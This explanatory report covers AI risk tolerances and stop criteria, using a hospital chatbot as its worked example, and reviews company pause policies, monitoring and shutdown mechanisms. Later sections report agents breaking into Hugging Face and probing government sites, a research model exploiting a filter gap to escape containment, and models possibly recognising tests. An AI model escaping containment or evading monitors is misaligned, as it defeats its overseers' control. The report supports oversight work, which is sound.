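Even if a supplier reports 3,000 urgent cases without a mistake, its system could still cause almost 10 severe injuries a year, 100 times the hospital's tolerance.

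Even 300,000 tests may not be enough, because a single failure would raise the number needed to about 474,000. If a doctor needs two minutes to judge each answer, 300,000 answers take 10,000 hours. The cases also have to differ in the ways real patients do, because 1,000 rewordings of each of 300 cases mostly test the same 300 things. When the supplier updates the model, the old results may no longer apply.

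The other numbers in the calculation are uncertain too. If three in ten wrong answers lead to severe injury, rather than one in ten, the assistant may make only one mistake in 300,000 urgent cases, and the hospital needs 900,000 tests without a mistake. The hospital should repeat the calculation with the highest plausible value for each estimate before it decides how many tests to run.

### When nobody can test the tolerance

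Few hospitals could run 300,000 tests. Raising the tolerance to 10 injuries a year would reduce the number to an affordable 3,000, but how many injuries patients should bear doesn't depend on the cost of testing.

Aviation has the same difficulty. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody tests a part for that long. Engineers combine parts that fail independently. If three such parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Copies of a program share the same faults, so for software, regulators ask for strict development and checking instead of a measured failure rate.

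The hospital could likewise add a simple filter that sends a nurse any conversation containing phrases such as "chest pain". If the filter catches 99% of the urgent cases that the assistant gets wrong, the hospital can still meet its tolerance when the assistant makes one mistake in 1,000. About 3,000 tests without an error would support the assistant's figure, and about 300 would support the filter's.

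This saving depends on the filter catching the assistant's own mistakes. A patient who writes "my arm feels funny and I'm sweating" might confuse both the assistant and the filter. If the filter catches only half of the assistant's mistakes, the same error rate gives five injuries a year, 50 times the tolerance. The hospital therefore has to test the filter on cases that the assistant got wrong, and it may need to write deliberately difficult cases to collect 300 such mistakes.

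The hospital could also start with a small pilot. With 20,000 conversations a year instead of 2 million, there would be 1,000 urgent cases, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would cause 0.1 injuries a year. The 3,000 clean tests would then appear to be enough. But the pilot would have only about 5,000 patients, so each would face a 1 in 50,000 risk of injury from missed emergencies, 100 times the risk the hospital allowed when it derived the figure. A limit on total injuries should therefore be paired with a limit on each person's risk. The hospital could meet both limits by having a nurse read every answer before the patient sees it during the pilot.

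The hospital can also narrow the assistant's job, for instance to opening hours, appointments and advice after routine operations. The assistant still has to recognise emergencies, but fewer patients will come to it with one.

If the hospital still can't show that the assistant meets the tolerance, it should record what it has shown and what it hasn't. Suppose its telephone advice line now leads to 25 severe injuries a year among the same patients. An assistant that passed all 3,000 tests would very probably be safer, even though the hospital couldn't show that it met the tolerance. A manager could reasonably choose the assistant, provided the record says that the tests support "fewer than 10 a year" and that the aim is 0.1. Once the assistant is in use, counting wrong answers would improve the estimate faster than counting injuries, because wrong answers are ten times as common.

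### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

The hospital knows its patients and how they will use the assistant. A developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about who might misuse it, so most developers have defined their limits by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model.

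One proposed method has three steps. First, the developer sets a threshold for unacceptable risk. It then builds a risk model that maps the paths from a capability to a harm, starting with a few important ones because nobody can list them all. Finally, it looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards.

Suppose a developer will let its model raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by at most one percentage point. Its analysts expect criminals to make 50 serious attempts a year with the model's help, so each attempt's chance of success can rise by about 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. They conclude that a model able to break into a realistic copy of a bank's network without human help would raise the chance of success by that much. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers can build the copy to check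 for it.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for putting numbers on risk tolerances. Companies often consider only whether a capability could cause a disaster, and ignore how likely that is. This can make a threshold needlessly strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or face good defences. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a developer compare biological and cyber risks and spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the number beforehand makes it harder to change later. A limit on risk also leaves the developer free to find better safeguards.

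The main objection is that estimates for rare events are too uncertain to use. They rest on few past incidents and leave out dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Raman and colleagues warn that the result may be a very broad range instead of a clear limit. In the cyber example, assuming 500 attempts a year instead of 50 would make the limit for each attempt ten times stricter.

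Such errors also multiply along a path. Suppose an estimate for a biological attack has five stages, and the analysts could be wrong by a factor of three at each. If every stage is too low by that factor, the final figure is 243 times too low. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the typical combined error is closer to a factor of 12. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different group of assessors, mainly because someone who doesn't see the whole path finds it harder to steer the total below the threshold. Separating the groups may also make the errors more independent.

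A capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty. A developer that sets its threshold at "breaks into a bank's network" is still making assumptions about attackers and defences, even if it never states them. Rough estimates can also reveal large mistakes. If a developer's biological threshold appears to allow 1,000 times as many expected deaths as its cyber threshold, an error of a factor of 12 in each estimate would not explain the difference, and the developer should recheck both thresholds.

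The objection is a good reason not to base decisions on the estimate alone. If the limit is 1% and the analysts' range runs from 0.1% to 10%, they can't tell whether the risk exceeds the limit. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and say that until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They list some uses for which a poor estimate is good enough, such as telling the board or ordering deeper tests when the figure is too high.

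### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies can replace one guess in a risk model with a measurement, but the number of people who will attempt the harmful task remains a guess.

Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can compare its threshold with either the average uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well). This choice can determine whether a result exceeds the threshold. In the invented study below, the threshold is an uplift of 10 percentage points.

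| People in each group | Succeed with web search | Succeed with the model | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 20% | 5 points | −5.5 to 15.5 points |
| 1,000 | 15% | 20% | 5 points | 1.7 to 8.3 points |

The average is below 10 in both studies, but only the larger one shows that an uplift above 10 is unlikely. When the interval includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues want more work with a larger sample. If the rule used only the average, a developer could pass by running a small study and getting lucky. Using the interval makes it harder to pass with a small study, so the developer has a reason to recruit enough people.

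Studies of difficult tasks can need an impractical number of participants. If 1% of people succeed with web search and 2% with the model, a study needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore choose easier tasks as stand-ins for the dangerous one, and readers have to judge how well those tasks represent it. The size of the uplift should also be given in percentage points, because "success doubled" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. These have very different consequences if 50 groups are trying.

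Methods for these studies are still developing. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Applied to a study of biological skills, they lead to four questions:

- **Statistical conclusion validity:** Did the study have enough people to separate a real effect from chance?
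- **Internal validity:** Did the model cause the difference, or did the group without it secretly use another chatbot?
- **Construct validity:** Does success at the harmless laboratory task show skill at the dangerous one?
- **External validity:** Would the result hold for a determined group with six months, as well as for paid volunteers with one afternoon?

They add the principle that other people should be able to inspect and repeat the work. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and records of which version of the testing system a study used. Without such a record, a developer that updates its model halfway through a study can't tell which version produced the uplift.

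NIST published a first draft of official US guidance on 24 November and will take comments until 22 February, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A developer that starts a study before the guidance is final should write down the task, sample size and threshold before recruiting anyone, so that it can't adjust them to suit the result.

### Acting at "substantial", before "severe"

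An organisation that waits until it reaches the limit has no time left to respond. Raman and colleagues advise placing intolerable-risk thresholds at about the point where a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, some way before the increase becomes "severe". They define "substantial" only as more than detectable, so each organisation has to choose its own figure.

A developer can choose the margin by estimating how much a model could improve before new safeguards are ready. Suppose a developer would not tolerate novices succeeding at 60% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task. Its models gain about four points a month, it tests every three months, and new safeguards take two months to build. A model could therefore gain 20 points in the five months between passing one test and getting safeguards after the next. If the test could be wrong by eight points, the margin should be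 28 points, and the developer should act at 32%. This calculation assumes steady improvement, so a developer that expects a sudden jump in ability needs a wider margin or more frequent tests.

Models that anyone can download require more caution because the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies. For these models, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They also want some thresholds set without taking safeguards into account, arguing that users in early 2025 could get around virtually all of them. Safeguards have since improved on models that run on a company's own servers, but the advice is still sound for downloadable models because a user can retrain a copy until it stops refusing.

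The same report also contains the claim that "Intolerable risks are absolute", and that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid their impacts. Read strictly, this would leave no room for a tolerance. If any chance of an engineered epidemic were unacceptable, even a barely detectable increase in that chance would be unacceptable, not just a "substantial" one. Yet Raman and colleagues say that a detectable increase need not be intolerable. They add that novices' access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if their chance of success were near zero, and they ask regulators for guidance on weighing risks against benefits before a risk becomes intolerable.

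These positions are compatible if "absolute" describes the outcome rather than every chance of it. No amount of profit would make an epidemic acceptable, but a biology department can still teach students how viruses spread, although one of them might someday misuse the knowledge. Even the strict sentence requires only "reasonable" efforts, and deciding what is reasonable involves considering cost. An organisation that calls a harm absolute must therefore still state the largest chance of it that it will accept. The margin of safety is the distance between that chance and the point at which the organisation acts.

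### Tiers in the EU Code and in bank supervision

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a similar approach from companies that sign its safety chapter. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, companies must define measurable tiers based on capabilities. They may also include estimates of risk or a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is appropriate. For other systemic risks, they may use different acceptance criteria where tiers would not be suitable.

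The Code requires at least one tier to be higher than the model has reached. A company whose model reaches the top level, as OpenAI's Astra did for cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework, therefore has to describe what would be worse. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, for tests that miss some of what the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around.

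Because companies choose their own criteria, two of them could set tiers that look alike but allow very different levels of risk. Regulators could check for this by asking each company for the rough risk estimate behind its tiers, even if neither estimate was good enough to base a release decision on.

The US bank regulator, the OCC, also uses tiers, but for deciding how closely to control a system. Its November 2026 framework gives an illustrative way to sort banks' AI uses by risk. Under it, the classification may depend on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

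Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. It also notes the advice to monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The hospital needs both kinds of monitoring, because an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time would still cause 10 severe injuries a year.

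The framework creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the regulator doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. Other organisations can borrow the method to decide where a full calculation is worth the work. The hospital's advice assistant would rank high, since its mistakes can be irreversible and nobody checks an answer before the patient reads it. A tool that drafts the canteen menu would not need a precise numerical tolerance.

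The regulator doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI, and wants them to manage AI risks within existing categories such as credit and compliance. This stops a bank from treating an unfair loan refusal as a technical matter just because a model made the decision. NIST's October draft on enterprise risk similarly encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms.

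Stating a risk tolerance in money requires care when outsiders bear the harm. If the hospital expects to pay $2 million for each severe injury, its tolerance of 0.1 severe injuries a year appears in the accounts as $200,000, which might also be the cost of a leaking roof. Unless the entry also gives the number of patients, executives could reasonably decide to repair the roof first.

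## Writing stop criteria that hold

A risk tolerance has no effect unless someone acts when it is exceeded. The hospital might find that its assistant severely injures five patients a year, 50 times its tolerance, and keep using it because the contract has two years left and nobody has agreed what to do. With a stop criterion, the hospital decides what to do before anyone knows whose project will be interrupted.

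### The parts of a stop criterion

"We will suspend the assistant if it becomes unsafe" is too vague to work, because a manager who wants to keep using it can always argue that it is still safe. A usable criterion has six parts.

| Part | What the organisation writes down |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or measurement that starts the process |
| Evidence | Who looks for the trigger, how often, and what counts as confirmation |
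| Decision | Who decides, by when, and what happens if nobody does |
| Action | Whether to pause training, withhold a release, restrict a use or withdraw the system |
| Safe stop | Who does the system's work while it is off, and who helps people it may already have harmed |
| Restart | What someone must show before the system runs again, and who has to be convinced |

A stop criterion that sets a deadline for a decision should also say what happens if no one decides in time. If the system keeps running by default, a manager can keep it going by being slow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that avoids this. When monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are alerted. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects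 them to pause the activity.

The right action depends on where the danger arises. Pausing training helps when a model might break out of the developer's computers. Withholding a release prevents customers from misusing the model but doesn't stop it from breaking out. Restricting a use makes sense when a model drafts letters well but gives poor medical advice. Withdrawing a model works only if it runs on the developer's servers, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

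The hospital also needs a plan for a sudden stop that it didn't order. If its supplier shuts down the underlying model because of a cyberattack elsewhere, the hospital immediately loses its assistant.

### More safeguards or a halt

Extra safeguards are enough without a halt if the organisation can add them before serious harm is likely, has already tested them, and can still measure what gets past them. If any of these conditions fails, a halt is usually safer. For example, a developer whose model has escaped a test environment through an unknown gap should not rely on a new filter in the same environment, because nobody knows what else is wrong with that environment.

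For the hospital, a halt means sending patients back to the telephone advice line. The assistant causes five severe injuries a year and the telephone line causes 25, so each week of a halt would add about 0.4 severe injuries. The hospital should therefore add safeguards first, and halt the assistant only if it is doing at least as badly as the telephone line or if a fault could injure many people at once.

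No patient or customer depends on a new model while it is being trained. A pause delays the model's benefits and costs the developer money, but it doesn't send anyone back to a more dangerous service. The evidence needed to justify pausing training can therefore be weaker than the evidence a hospital needs to switch off a working system.

### A rule for the hospital's assistant

The hospital runs the assistant with a filter that sends apparent emergencies to a nurse. If both meet their targets, about one wrong answer a year reaches a patient with an urgent condition. The hospital's rule could read as follows, with invented figures:

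> Every morning, nurses read the conversations of all patients who came to the emergency department within two days of using the assistant, and count each wrong answer that reached an urgent patient. If they find two wrong answers within 90 days, or one that led to a severe injury, a nurse must approve every answer in conversations that mention any symptom on a long list. The same safeguard applies if nobody has done the morning check for two days, or if the supplier has changed the model without notice. The assistant stops answering patients if nurses find three wrong answers within seven days, or if staff discover that it gives the same wrong answer to a common emergency every time. The senior nurse on duty takes the required step within 30 minutes of a report, without asking permission, unless there is proof that the report is mistaken. The decision stands until the medical director reviews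 it, which must happen within 24 hours. While the assistant is off, patients see the emergency number and the number of the telephone advice line. Eight nurses on call join the line within an hour, and 15 from a neighbouring hospital join the next morning. Five others reread the past day's conversations that mention a listed symptom, and phone anyone whom the assistant wrongly told to wait. The assistant restarts only after the project team has explained the cause in writing, the repaired assistant has answered 3,000 new urgent test cases without an error, the filter has caught all of 300 mistakes that testers collected with deliberately difficult cases, and the medical director and a doctor from another hospital have both signed. Nurses must still approve answers about listed symptoms for the first two weeks after the restart. If the assistant has not met the restart conditions within 60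 days, the hospital withdraws it for good. Nobody may change this rule during a halt or while nurse approval is required. The hospital rehearses a halt twice a year.

The morning check will miss some errors, because some patients recover at home or go to another hospital. Suppose it finds three in five. If the assistant is within its tolerance, the chance of finding two wrong answers in a given 90 days is about 1%, so Step 1 will seldom be a false alarm. If the filter catches only half of the assistant's mistakes, 50 wrong answers reach urgent patients each year and nurses find 30 of them, the second after about three and a half weeks on average.

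Finding three wrong answers in a week suggests there were about five, or 260 a year. One in ten leads to a severe injury, so the assistant would be causing 26 severe injuries a year, about as many as the telephone line. A repeated wrong answer has its own trigger because a faulty update could injure dozens of people before the morning check found three wrong answers.

Providing nurses to cover for the assistant is the most expensive part. The assistant has about 5,500 conversations a day. If a quarter of these became phone calls, and each nurse could take 60 calls in a shift, the hospital would need 23 more nurses. Without them, a patient having a stroke might wait on hold for an hour, which could be worse than using the faulty assistant. Step 1 is much cheaper. If one conversation in five mentions a listed symptom and each takes two minutes to check, five nurses can do the work.

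### What AI companies now promise

Anthropic has changed its promise the most. It originally committed to temporarily pause training if its progress outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI says the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

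In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model meets that definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it automates AI research enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

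- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

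In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy, make the final decisions. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes its promises more specific. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a model with a High capability. If a model reaches Critical, the next level up, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Neither rule requires a halt once OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough.

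In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools.

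OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output. If the system itself breaks down, model output also stops.

These rules work well for stopping a single misbehaving job. They help less in deciding when a whole model is too dangerous to develop, because a model can gain a dangerous ability without ever accessing the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Most stop criteria instead let a run continue until there is a reason to stop it. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which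 are evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation.

| Policy | When the company should stop or delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Safeguards fall behind what its models can do | Anthropic could revise the safeguards it required |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors are careful, and its own safeguards fall short | One careless competitor can remove both duties to delay |
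| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches High (no release) or Critical (safeguards needed in development too) | OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Nothing happens if monitoring misses the problem |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet | It covers one kind of event |

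Meta and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, compares such documents across the industry in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element it lists is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before its safeguards are ready. METR also stresses that each company's policy is different, so one company's commitment is a poor guide to another's.

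### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has tested these ideas in practice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one, and some resumed under tighter controls. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities.

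These two developments led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Before starting that run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and the model behaved as intended.

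OpenAI had written part of the relevant rule beforehand. Its framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model, and the company acted when it only suspected that Astra was one. But OpenAI judged at the time that a break-in should pause training and that two weeks would be long enough, and its announcement doesn't cite an earlier rule for either judgement.

The other pause followed an escape on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

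In this case the trigger existed and monitoring detected it, but the action didn't follow. The run lasted about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule gives staff to dismiss an alert.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the escape. It said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished further tests in which people tried to defeat them. OpenAI would not continue training the model that had escaped and planned to start a fresh run instead. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes a looser condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Completed tests are a better condition because a company can become confident without new evidence, but the tests also need a pass mark. OpenAI also said it expected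 to pause again.

Both pauses began only after agents had escaped, but they show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet addresses much the same failure as the September escape. The 35-second limit would have helped less than it seems to, because the clock starts only when someone decides to intervene, and in September up to 18 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the alert.

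### Whether to stop while competitors carry on

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that society faces the combined risk from all developers. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies determine the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The most careful one pauses, and its customers and researchers move to competitors with weaker safeguards, which adds 1.5 points. The total rises from 5 to 5.5. But if two competitors also pause, the total might fall to 3, even allowing for the customers who move. Whether a pause raises or lowers the total risk therefore depends on how competitors react, which nobody knows in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

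The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". In this view, Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Competition makes pausing hard, which is when a promise to pause is most useful. If every developer will stop only when the others do, none of them has to stop first.

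In return, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small. These disclosures give governments better information than a promise that a company might quietly abandon, but they still leave the public exposed to the risk in the meantime.

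OpenAI similarly argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its proposal to address this by requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be.

Yet OpenAI paused twice without any such agreement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August Anthropic saw no need to pause as well. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. This is only one case, and a company that survives a two-week pause might not survive a year-long one. But it suggests that competition is a much better excuse for refusing a long halt than a short one. A company could promise unconditionally to stop for up to a month to repair a known fault, and make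 only longer halts depend on what its competitors do.

### How stop criteria fail

**The organisation moves the line as it gets closer.** This is easier to check at Anthropic, whose policy includes a history of its changes, than at companies that replace the old text. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy so that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the level it originally chose didn't justify those safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. It explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, rather than from a few employees stealing a model.

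Both reasons may be correct, and an organisation that never revised a line would be ignoring what it had learned. But the timing should make readers suspicious. Someone with no stake in the model could ask whether the company would have made the same change if its models had been nowhere near the line.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision shows how much a definition can matter. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI systems doing research, and their work brings it back to normal. AI is then doubling the pace of progress, but Anthropic wouldn't treat its threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before. The company reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Readers who worry mainly about people losing control of the research might want this case to count as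 crossing the threshold.

**An exception for competitors applies most of the time.** Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors. Three are careful, but the fourth is careless and about to build a highly capable model. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Uncertainty therefore tends to free the company from its duty to delay, whereas under OpenAI's 30-minute rule it leads to a pause. A sign of this failure is that a company justifies continuing mostly by pointing to other companies.

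**Nobody can detect the trigger.** The best evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

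The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block its publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' doubts are still a serious problem for any rule such as "pause if the risk rises above low", because the risk could rise without anyone noticing. Limited abilities also protect only temporarily, since each new model is likely to be more capable.

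A clean result from a weak test provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a test detects half of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%. If the test instead detects 95% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

Even well-informed evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning loses most of its value if it comes months late, from an outside reviewer.

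Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the same risk report, highlights a gap in the programs that screen for chemical and biological misuse, which went unnoticed for 11 months. It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

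A trigger that has never fired may therefore mean either that the system is safe or that the detector is broken. An organisation can test the detector by planting faults. The hospital could add 20 conversations with known errors to the nurses' morning pile. If the nurses caught only eight, the hospital would know that a month without the trigger firing was weak evidence of safety. This test takes far fewer resources than the monitoring at OpenAI, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches.

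**The person who decides gains from continuing.** At Anthropic, the chief executive has a say in the final decision. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject their internal safety advisers' recommendations. Both arrangements leave the decision to people who understand the system and can act quickly, but whose company loses money and customers during a pause.

The hospital's medical director will face the same pressure. If 23 extra nurses cost $500 each a day, a halt costs $11,500 a day, or $115,000 after ten days. This is why the rule lets one nurse stop the assistant but requires a doctor from another hospital to help restart it. The hospital should also record every alert and what followed. If a manager has dismissed all 12 alerts, either the alerts are useless or the manager is wrong to dismiss them, and an outsider should read them to find out which.

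**Nobody has rehearsed the stop.** OpenAI's September shutdown failed during a real escape, and a drill is a safer way to discover that a mechanism doesn't work. The following month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little supervision. Its practices include deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, enforcing those responses automatically, building ways to terminate an agent's activity quickly, and running drills.

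The agencies also treat resuming as a separate stage and say to "Verify and Strengthen Containment" first. Strengthening is important because restoring the pre-incident containment would also restore the gap that the agent used.

A drill often reveals faults that would not show up in any document. When the hospital first switches off its assistant on a quiet evening, it might discover that the telephone number on the screen is out of date, that three of the eight nurses on call have changed jobs, and that the only person with the password is on holiday. The hospital can fix all of these problems by the next day.
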